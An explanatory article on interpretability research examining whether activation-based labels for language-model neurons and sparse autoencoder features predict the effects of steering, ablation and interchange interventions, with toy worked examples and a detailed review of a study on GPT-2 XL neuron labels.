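# Evidence that activation-based feature labels fail to predict causal effects

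## What a feature label is and how it is tested

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "days of the week" or "text in Arabic script", that researchers attach to one small part of a language model. Labels are used in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining what happens inside it. Researchers usually write a label by collecting the texts on which the part is most active and describing what they have in common. People then often use the label to choose which part to turn up or switch off, hoping that the model's behaviour will change as the label suggests. Since 2023, a series of studies has tested whether labels written this way can predict these changes.

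A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. To compute them, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token in the text, and its layers update that vector one after another. A feature is a unit inside the model that takes a numerical value, called its activation, on each token. It can be a single neuron or a direction that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's vectors.

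### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Each layer of a standard language model contains a feed-forward network. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling methods, write its output as

h = act(h̃ W₁) W₂

where h̃ is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and act is a simple non-linear function. A neuron is one of the values in the middle, after act and before W₂. Column j of W₁ determines how strongly neuron j activates on a given vector. Row j of W₂ is what the neuron adds to the model's state when it does. So even a single neuron has an input side and an output side, with separate weights for each.

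Neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to recover those combinations. It learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. The paper's main example turned the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

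For an internal vector x, the activation of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

and the SAE's reconstruction of x is

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and cᵢ are learned offsets. The encoder direction eᵢ determines when the feature activates, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the internal state when it does. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations, but they still have an encoder and a decoder.

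In an invented example, the internal vector has two entries, x = (2, 1), and the SAE has three features, with b = 0 and every cᵢ = −0.5. The encoder directions are (1, 0.5), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). Feature 1 comes out at 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Features 2 and 3 both come out at −1.5, which ReLU turns into zero. If the decoder direction of feature 1 is (0.8, 0.6), which is similar but not identical to its encoder direction, the reconstruction is 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). Subtracting this from the true vector gives the SAE's reconstruction error, (0.4, −0.2).

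The language model normally runs without the SAE, and researchers compute feature values separately. The SAE's training also does not depend on what the model does with the vector afterwards. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage. Because a feature's downstream effects played no part in finding it, researchers can use those effects as an independent check on whether the feature matters to the model or merely reflects patterns in the text.

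### From activations to a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern most later work follows. In that study, GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the procedure to SAE features.

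The researchers run the model over a corpus of 10 million tokens, in passages of 256, and record where each feature activates and how strongly. The choice of corpus affects which features can be labeled. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of a layer's features never activated on this sample, so there was nothing to describe. For each remaining feature, the researchers select 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it activates, mark the active tokens and list their strengths. They then ask a second language model, the explainer, to state briefly what the marked text has in common, and they use its answer as the label. Another model scores the label against snippets with known activations.

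A feature's label depends on which snippets the explainer receives. The common choice is the snippets that activate the feature most strongly. The automatic pipeline of Neuronpedia, a public site where people look up SAE features and their labels, uses the top five activating sentences. Paulo and colleagues compared this kind of selection with sampling across the whole range of activation strengths. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Sampled examples showed that the feature also activates on "buff" and on the television character Buffy, and the broader label was better at identifying activating snippets (93% against 74%). For another feature, the strongest examples produced a clear label about food and leftovers that scored 89%, while the sampled ones produced a vague label about prepositions and articles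 that scored 54%, close to chance. On average, labels from sampled examples scored slightly higher.

### Scoring a label

Three scores are in wide use, and in each of them a language model has to make predictions from the label.

In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the scoring model receives the label and a text and estimates the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the recorded activations. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring 0.8 or more.

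Detection is coarser and takes less compute. The scoring model is given whole snippets and predicts which ones activate the feature. If the label is about the tight end position in American football, the model should classify a snippet about a tight end for the Patriots as activating and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* as non-activating.

Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scoring model is given snippets with some tokens highlighted and classifies the highlighting as right or wrong. With the football label, it should accept a snippet with "tight end" highlighted and reject one with "about" and "men" highlighted. The research group EleutherAI, which described detection and fuzzing in a July 2024 post, made its wrong examples by highlighting tokens on which the feature was inactive.

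The scores for a single label can differ sharply. Paulo and colleagues report that one feature's label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a highlighted web address is much easier than working out which parts of it activate the feature. Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores.

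A bad label can also score highly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. Bills and colleagues computed their score from five passages containing top activations and five chosen at random, so the score can reflect this error only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label can score perfectly. EleutherAI similarly argues that, for a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" could do well in simulation despite being too broad.

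Better sampling can fix much of this, but a more basic limit would remain. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all score a label against recorded activations, so the scores carry no direct information about the feature's effects. Suppose someone kept a model's lower layers, up to the point where the SAE reads its vector, and replaced everything above them. Every feature would activate exactly as before on any given text, and all three methods would give the same labels the same scores, yet raising a feature could now change the output in an entirely different way.

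The labels may still help predict effects. A real model's lower and upper layers learned together, so it would be odd if what activates a feature had nothing to do with what the feature does. But that connection needs its own test. Paulo and colleagues themselves call activation-based scores "correlational", and they add an intervention score that rates descriptions by a feature's effect on generated text. Feldhus and Kopf concluded in late 2025 that most automated measures of label quality were still correlational.

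### Changing a feature

To test effects directly, researchers change a feature's value while the model runs and compare the output with that of an untouched run.

Steering means raising the value. One can clamp the feature, fixing it at a chosen high number whatever the input, or add a constant to whatever value it already has. In the invented example, clamping feature 1 at 10 raises it by 8, so the internal vector moves from (2, 1) to (2, 1) + 8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (8.4, 5.8). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the general form as

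h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where h is the internal vector, D holds the decoder directions, and z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit. This form keeps the reconstruction error in place. Replacing the vector with the SAE's edited reconstruction would give (8, 6) instead, and any change in the output would then mix the effect of the feature with the damage from dropping the error.

Steering can show that a feature is able to push the output in some direction. But a very strong intervention can make almost any feature produce a fixed, repetitive output, so researchers often match interventions by KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from their normal values. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tuned the strength for each feature until the divergence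 reached 0.25 or 0.5, and found that higher targets made the text degenerate. Even at a matched strength, steering may take the feature to values it never reaches on ordinary text, so the results are better evidence of what the feature could do than of what it normally does.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution by setting its value to zero or to its average. In the example, zeroing feature 1 leaves (0.4, −0.2), which is the reconstruction error. If the output gets worse in some respect, the feature was contributing to it on that text. A null result is harder to interpret because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, other pathways may carry the same information. A model can therefore use a feature and still perform as well without it.

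An interchange intervention replaces the feature's value on one input with the value it takes on another. Huang and colleagues explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is". The researcher runs the model on a source prompt with, say, 1998 as Y, and stores the neuron's value z. The next run uses a base prompt with 2023, where everything proceeds as usual except that the neuron takes the value z. If the neuron alone carries the year, the model should now answer 1999 instead of 2024. In symbols, with M for the model, b for the base, s for the source, a for the neuron and τ for the part of the behaviour under study, the claim is

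τ(M with a ← z, run on b) = τ(M run on s)

and the share of swaps for which it holds is the interchange accuracy. This is a more demanding test than steering, because the label has to say which particular change should follow and not merely what general topic should become more prominent. The inserted value is also one that the model produces by itself. On the other hand, the method needs a task that depends on the labelled concept and that the model already solves reliably. Few labels come with such a task ready-made.

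A successful intervention shows what the edit does, but explaining how the unedited model computes its answer takes further evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which researchers edit a direction made of two components, one that tracks the concept but is disconnected from the output and another that can affect the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes a signal from the first component to the second, which changes the answer through a pathway the model did not previously use.

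Bricken and colleagues applied several of these checks to one feature, which activates mainly on Arabic script. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they gave the model a prompt that counted from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script, consistent with the label.

### Reading effects from the vocabulary

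There is a cheaper way to estimate an effect, without running the model at all. Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, the one that normally turns the final internal vector into logits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write it as

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's vector, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the output matrix. The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens at the top are those the feature directly promotes, and those at the bottom are those it suppresses.

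Suppose the two-entry model has three tokens with output vectors (1, 1) for "rain", (0.5, −0.5) for "the" and (−1, 0) for "tax". If we ignore the rescaling, feature 1, whose decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6), scores 1.4 on "rain", 0.1 on "the" and −0.8 on "tax". Feature 1 therefore promotes "rain", which we could not have learned from its encoder direction.

The projection covers only the feature's direct path to the output and ignores its effects through the layers in between. Bricken and colleagues list other ways the projection can overstate a feature's role. For example, the feature's activations may be too small to matter, or the feature may activate only where other features have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely.

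Token change is the more direct measurement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues run the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and record all the logits. They then repeat the run with the feature clamped at a high value and average the change in logit for every token in the vocabulary. Amplifying the feature promotes the tokens whose logits rise most. In the invented model, which has no further layers, clamping feature 1 at 10 raises the logit of "rain" by 8 × 1.4 = 11.2, so the two methods agree. In a deep model they can give different results, because the change also passes through the later layers.

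An explainer model can produce an output-based description from either list of tokens instead of from activating snippets. These descriptions can also fail to capture a feature, since some features, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text, may have no natural expression in words from the vocabulary.

### Encoded and used

All these methods rest on a distinction between the information a feature encodes and the information the model uses, which Huang and colleagues take from earlier work by Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov. A feature encodes a piece of information if one can read it off the feature's value, and the model uses that information if the value makes a corresponding difference to what the model does next. For example, a neuron could rise and fall reliably with the year mentioned in a prompt while the model computes the next year entirely from other neurons. The label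 "years" would then correctly describe what the neuron encodes, but changing the neuron would not alter the dates the model produces.

A model can also use information for a purpose that the label doesn't specify. When OpenAI released its neuron labels, it gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter or might advance a count of sentences. The label "periods" fits both kinds of neuron equally well, and would get the same simulation score for both if they had the same activations, but raising those activations would have different effects. Experiments on labelled features vary in their models, interventions and measures of success, but they all test whether the label alone is enough to predict what happens when the feature is changed.

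## Why a label can be right about inputs and wrong about effects

A label can describe a feature's activations perfectly and give no information about its effect, as a model with two-entry vectors can show. The invented feature has encoder direction (1, 0.5) and offset −0.5. Suppose passages about the weather give the internal vector (2, 1), passages about cooking give (−1, 1) and passages about taxes give (0, −1). The feature's activation is 2 on the weather passages and zero on the others, so the label "weather" describes its activations perfectly.

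Now raise the feature by an amount δ. Along the direct path to the output, the logit of token t changes by

Δℓ(t) = δ (u_t · d)

where d is the feature's decoder direction and u_t is the token's output vector, its row in the output matrix. The encoder direction does not appear in this formula, and the decoder direction does not appear in the formula for the activation. With δ = 5, two possible decoder directions give these changes:

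| Token | Output vector | Change if d = (0.8, 0.6) | Change if d = (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (1, 1) | +7 | +1 |
| the | (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| tax | (−1, 0) | −4 | +3 |

Both versions of the feature activate on the same texts, so they would get the same label and the same score. Yet steering with the first promotes "rain", while steering with the second promotes "tax". Swapping the output vectors of "rain" and "tax" would also make the first version promote "tax", without any change to the feature itself. To predict the effect from the label, we also need to know how the decoder direction and the output matrix relate to the activating texts.

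### Two features from real models

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model writes about war. The two are related because the feature promotes the word "war" in contexts where people speak of a trade war or a bidding war. But someone who relied on the label "business competition" and amplified the feature to get more text about markets would get text about war instead. The label accurately describes the text leading up to the active token, but the feature affects what comes next.

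In another example, the label and the effect are harder to reconcile. The activation-based label of a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, is about political events and milestones, but the tokens the feature promotes are about days, weeks, weekends and months.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature with the opposite problem in layer 32 of the larger Gemma 2 9B. Raising its activation makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score about 0.5. The feature activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next. Passages as different as a restaurant review and a report of a trial can lead up to such a word, so a label that covered them all would have to reproduce much of the model's computation up to that point. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature,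 meaning one that causes an easily described property of the output. They expect that the inputs of such features may become harder to explain in more capable models, while some of the effects stay simple.

### Other ways for effects to depart from labels

The formula for Δℓ covers only the direct path, but most features are followed by more layers. Suppose a later neuron's activation rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first entry of the vector, and the neuron adds (−2, −1) to the vector for each unit of activation. Raising the weather feature by 5, with the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6), changes the vector by (4, 3). The neuron's activation rises by 4 and adds (−8, −4), so the total change is (−4, −1). The logit of "rain" falls by 5 and that of "tax" rises by 4, although "rain" is still the top token for the feature under vocabulary projection.

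Most neurons seem to act indirectly. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained their own language models and examined every neuron in the largest (405 million parameters). Only one neuron in twelve moved the next-token logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten neurons moved the logits by less than this, and later layers used their output. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and the models are small, but vocabulary projection would be a poor guide to most of these neurons.

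A feature can also affect a model without promoting any recognisable token. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. They used only the model's weights to pick out SAE features that should change which tokens the next layer draws on. They then set these features to zero, and did the same to comparison features with decoder directions of similar length. Zeroing features that affect a token's query, the vector used to score which tokens to draw on, typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as zeroing the comparison features, depending on the model and layer. We could not have learned this from the activating texts or the promoted tokens.

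Labels can also mislead when features overlap. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes six neurons that activate in different contexts, one on conjunctions in mid-clause, for example, and another on lists and ordinals. Their output directions have cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Steering any of these neurons should therefore push the model in a broadly similar direction, even though their labels would suggest six different effects. Overlap can also hide a feature's effect, since removing the feature may change nothing if another still carries the same information.

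Steering's effects are harder to interpret when it pushes the model's vectors outside their usual range. For example, a later neuron might activate only when the first entry exceeds 5. It would be inactive on ordinary weather text, where that entry is 2, but clamping the feature at 10 would raise the entry to 8.4 and activate it. The measured effect would then include the neuron's output, even though the feature doesn't normally activate that neuron.

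Shifts of this kind can be large. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that subtracting 1,000 units of a single decoder direction in a Qwen model left the internal vector at 1.57 times its normal length. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector will almost surely produce internal vectors that no prompt could produce. However, this theorem only rules out exact matches. Because all possible prompts can be listed, their vectors are only scattered points in a continuous space, and almost any change to a vector would miss them all. The steered vector's distance from those points therefore matters more than whether it matches one exactly.

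*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's normal activations lie near a curved surface, and that later layers become less reliable as steering moves activations away from it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives some support for this. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering in a straight line led to outputs far from the model's normal range of behaviour, while steering along a curved path fitted to normal activations changed the outputs smoothly and in order. So when a steering result contradicts a label, either the label or the steering method may be at fault.

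### Reasons to expect agreement

SAE training would not keep the "tax" version of the weather feature, because its reconstruction error is too high. For the vector (2, 1) and an activation of 2, the decoder direction (−0.6, 0.8) gives a reconstruction of (−1.2, 1.6) and a squared error of 10.6. The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives a squared error of 0.2.

More generally, we can hold the activations fixed and ask which decoder direction minimizes the squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

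dᵢ ∝ Σ fᵢ(x) rᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the training vectors x, and rᵢ(x) is what remains of x after subtracting the offset b and the contributions of all other features. The decoder direction is therefore a weighted average of what the model's vectors contain when the feature is active, once the other features have accounted for their share. The strongest activations get the most weight, and these come from the same texts that people usually read to write the label. This is a good reason to expect a label to say something about the decoder direction.

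The argument applies most directly to SAEs trained on the residual stream, because they learn to reconstruct the same vector that later layers read and add to. Near the end of the model, that vector largely reflects which tokens are likely to come next, so a feature's decoder direction should promote words that tend to follow its activating texts. The "reputation" feature fits this pattern because it promotes words about reputation and activates where they are likely. The "war" feature probably does too, since "war" is a plausible next word in many of the sentences that activate it. In both cases the activating texts contain a clue to the effect, but finding it requires looking at what comes next in them as well as what they have in common.

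Some design choices strengthen the link between what activates a feature and what the feature does. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes starting the decoder as a copy of the encoder, so that each feature begins training with matching encoder and decoder directions. Some language models, including Gemma 2, use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into logits. In these models, a direction that resembles the input vector for "rain" will also tend to promote "rain".

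After training, the two directions are usually similar but not the same. Liu and Deng measured an average cosine of about 0.8 between them in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2. In early layers, it fell to about 0.55. The figures were much lower in Llama Scope, a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

A difference between a feature's encoder and decoder directions can be harmless. Suppose two features contribute the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. To measure the first without interference from the second, the encoder direction must be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), as (1, −0.75) is. Its cosine with the decoder direction (1, 0) is only 0.8, yet the feature detects precisely what it contributes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make the general point that a good detector need not resemble the signal it detects, and they take the decoder direction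 as the better representation of a feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine of 0.57 between the two directions, with lower values for features that closely resembled others, as this explanation predicts.

If the decoder direction reflects the activating texts, it should help predict them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this when choosing how to do vocabulary projection. They wrote descriptions from the tokens closest to either the encoder or the decoder direction, then had a language model use each description to write sentences that should activate the feature. For 64 features in Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder descriptions passed 27% of the time and the encoder descriptions 14%. The samples were small and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the decoder direction carries some information about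 the inputs.

### Where the link is weakest

No reconstruction objective keeps a neuron's input and output weights similar, so training can pair them in any way that improves the model's predictions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared these weights in 12 models. The neurons in these models are gated, meaning each has two input vectors and multiplies its responses to them. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about 25% of neurons had an output vector whose cosine similarity with one of their input vectors was above 0.5 in absolute value. Many of the other neurons had output vectors that still pointed somewhat towards or away from what activated them.

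Their case studies, which they chose to be easy to interpret, show how much the relation between a neuron's inputs and its effects can vary. One neuron in the model OLMo 7B activates where "review" is already a likely next word, such as after the description of an e-book, and makes that word more likely. Another activates where "today" or "nowadays" would fit, including in a sentence about how quickly social media tools come and go. It makes "these" more likely, apparently because of the phrase "these days". A label such as "remarks about current trends" might describe this neuron's inputs well, but few people would guess its effect from that label.

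A neuron that detects a concept may add more of it or take some away, and the activating texts alone do not show which. In Oh and colleagues' largest model, 83% of neurons had an output vector that pointed at least slightly against the direction that activated them, compared with half before training. Gerstner and Schütze found the reverse tendency in the early-middle layers of all 12 of their models, with a shift towards opposition near the end of the network. The type of neuron may explain the difference, since Oh and colleagues' main models did not use gated neurons.

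Labels for SAE features in early layers may also fail to predict effects, particularly in models with separate input and output matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng counted the features whose closest tokens formed a coherent group. On the input side, such features were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. On the output side, they were nearly absent at first and made up more than half of the features in the last layer. A label such as "the word bank" may therefore be exactly right about an early feature's inputs even if the feature has no clear direct effect on any token and its influence depends on what later layers do with it.

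Theory can show that an accurate label does not guarantee a matching effect. It also roughly suggests that labels should predict effects best for SAE features late in the residual stream, and worst for neurons and early features. How often labels fail depends on the weights that training produces, so only experiments on real models can measure it.

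## Swapping the activations of labelled neurons

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether the labels GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, predict the neurons' effects. The labels and the model are dated now, but the experiment is still useful because it tested the same labels against both activations and effects.

### OpenAI's own check

OpenAI had made a limited check of effects when it released the labels. Its main score was the simulation score, a correlation between estimated and recorded activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a second score, for which the OpenAI team ran the model with the estimated activations in place of the real ones:

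ablation score = 1 − D(estimated) / D(average)

D(estimated) is how far the replacement moves the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) and averaged over many texts. D(average) is the same quantity when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. If the estimated activations moved the probabilities by 0.01 and the average activation moved them by 0.04, the score would be 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the model's output is the same as in a normal run.

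This score was expensive to compute. OpenAI found that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for it, and mostly used the correlation.

Even a perfect ablation score would not show that a label predicts an effect. If GPT-4 can estimate every activation exactly from the label, the replacement changes nothing and the score is 1, whatever the neuron does to the output. Both versions of the invented weather feature would score 1, although one promotes "rain" and the other "tax". The ablation score still tests how well a label predicts activations, but it gives more weight to errors that change the output more. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its summary, which describes the method as explaining a neuron "without saying anything about its downstream effects".

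### How well the labels described activations

Huang and colleagues tested activations first. About 1,700 of OpenAI's 307,200 labels, the top 0.6%, had a correlation score of at least 0.8, and the researchers drew 300 of these at random. OpenAI itself reported that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each label. For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the other, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

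Precision, the share of strings fitting the label that activated the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating strings that fit the label, averaged 0.50. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, was 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, F1 was zero. So the labels carried information about their neurons, but on average about a third of the strings that fit a label didn't activate its neuron, and half of the strings that did activate it didn't fit the label.

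These figures count any activation above zero. That threshold is lenient for precision, because a barely positive activation counts as a success, but strict for recall, because weak activations outside the label count as much as strong ones.

One neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days that did not follow "on". Another neuron, whose label described small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on "drastic" and "major", so there is no good reason to expect that raising its activation would make a text sound more modest. In a hand check of 100 labels with errors of this kind, at least six involved opposites. Most of the unexpected activations were on text with no clear relation to the label, though the text often formed a coherent concept of its own.

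OpenAI's original scores did not predict these errors. Across the 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was about −0.1. All of these labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, however, so the score may still predict F1 over its full range.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to how OpenAI chose its ten scoring passages. In their example, a neuron activates only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000" and agree with the label, so only the five random ones can reveal the error. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", OpenAI would have needed about 3,000 random passages per neuron for a 95% chance of catching the mistake. Huang and colleagues drew their test strings from the label, so about half would contain "2001" and precision would fall to 0.5.

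Their method also has a drawback, since it treats every string that fits the label as equally important. A label that is wrong only about very rare words loses as much precision as one that is wrong about common words, although the first would seldom mislead anyone on ordinary text.

The researchers also tested whether groups of neurons with similar labels were better than single neurons at predicting whether a string fit the label. The prediction used a weighted sum of the group's activations, with weights learned from extra sentences. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60, against 0.29 for a random neuron treated the same way. With 16 neurons, it was 0.73, against 0.69 for 16 random ones. Sixteen random neurons from a layer therefore contained nearly as much information about a concept as sixteen chosen by their labels. This matters for the causal test, which also used large groups.

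### From one neuron to the top K percent

The causal test used interchange interventions, in which the model processes a base prompt while one or more neurons take the values they had on a source prompt. With the template "The year after Y is", the model should then give the source prompt's answer. The swap fails if the answer stays the same or changes to a third year.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the swap succeeds. A concept may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers ranked neurons by how confidently a given method matched them to the concept and swapped the top K percent together, for values of K from 1 to 100. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so even K = 1 means swapping 64 neurons in a layer.

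Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, ten of them carry the year, and the answer changes only if a swap includes at least eight of those ten. A method that ranks these ten highest reaches 100% at K = 10. Ten random neurons would include one of them on average and would almost always score zero. A method whose top ten include four of them also scores zero, although it finds four times as many as chance would. At K = 100, every method swaps the whole layer and gets the same accuracy, so only smaller values of K can distinguish between methods.

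The year template was only an illustration. For the experiment, the researchers chose six concepts that together covered 27% of all the labels, and wrote two tasks for each:

| Concept | Share of labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; place one year before or after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense; tell whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
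| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; name the office a person held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the tense that fits; name the next day |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | Make a verb agree with a noun; make a pronoun agree with a noun |

They confirmed that GPT-2 XL got the inputs for each task right. They then filled each template with at least 30 strings that fit the label and paired the resulting prompts at random to make 256 tests. In the first 24 layers, they swapped values at the tokens that expressed the concept, such as "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is". In later layers, they swapped values at the last token, just before the answer.

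The experiment compared the neurons chosen by label with two other selections of the same size. One was random. The other ignored the labels and took the neurons whose measured activations were high on the concept's tokens and low on the other tokens in the test prompts.

On most tasks, swapping the activations of neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as swapping those of random neurons. The exception was numbers, where the neurons chosen by label had more effect than random ones. Across the tasks, neurons chosen by measured activation had a far larger effect than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by measured activation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

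### Labels, neurons or tasks

The result is hard to blame on neurons alone, because measured activations were enough to find sets of neurons of the same size that did control the answers. Much of the useful information therefore seems to have been lost when GPT-4 reduced each neuron's activations to a short phrase, and the low precision and recall also suggest this. Labels built from measured activation on labelled data may avoid that loss. However, the comparison was not quite even, because the researchers measured activations on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 had written its labels from general text.

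Rare concepts are a weaker test of the labels. Only 0.1% of labels mention plural endings, an average of about six neurons per layer. Most neurons in a set of 64 chosen for this concept must therefore have labels about something else, so it's unsurprising that the set behaves like a random one. Rarity doesn't explain the results for verbs or locations, which had hundreds of labels per layer. Numbers had the most, at about 830 per layer, and were the only concept where the labels helped.

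Single neurons may also be the wrong unit. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour. In the first layer, 20% of the neurons, or about 1,280, produced most of the effect. In the middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap neurons across several consecutive layers to see any effect. OpenAI also found evidence that single neurons are hard to label. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well, and that the labels for those combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons.

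Pushing a single neuron hard enough can change a model's behaviour. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, researchers pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. But each push added a vector 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the model's internal vector. An interchange intervention only sets a neuron to a value it takes on another real prompt, so the two results are compatible.

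The failures may also be due to the tasks. Two neurons labelled "numbers" may have different functions. For example, one might detect a number while another compares two numbers. Two tasks cannot cover every use, so Huang and colleagues treat success on even one task as strong evidence for a label, while each failure only reduces confidence in it.

The swaps are also a poor match for the labels, because both prompts in a pair contained a string that fit the label. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every number and 0 on everything else. The label "numbers" is exactly right, but swapping the neuron's activation between a prompt with 2 miles and one with 7 miles replaces 3 with 3, so the answer cannot change. To pass the test, neurons must have different activations for different numbers, which the label doesn't describe. A fairer test of such a neuron would swap its activation between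 a prompt with a number and one without, and check whether the model still treats the word as a number. This mismatch weakens the result as evidence against labels in general, but it does less to explain the gap between the two selection methods. Choosing neurons by measured activation also favours those that respond to every member of a concept, yet as a group their activations still differed enough between prompts to change the answers.

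The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these labels were a poor guide to which neurons control specific answers in GPT-2 XL. It gives much less evidence about the looser prediction that raising a neuron's activation would make the model write more about the topic in its label.

### The 2026 case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had believed. If they are right, the poor results of 2023 may be due more to the tools and models of the time than to neurons themselves.

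The best-known argument comes from Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started OpenAI's labelling project, in which only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how far one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

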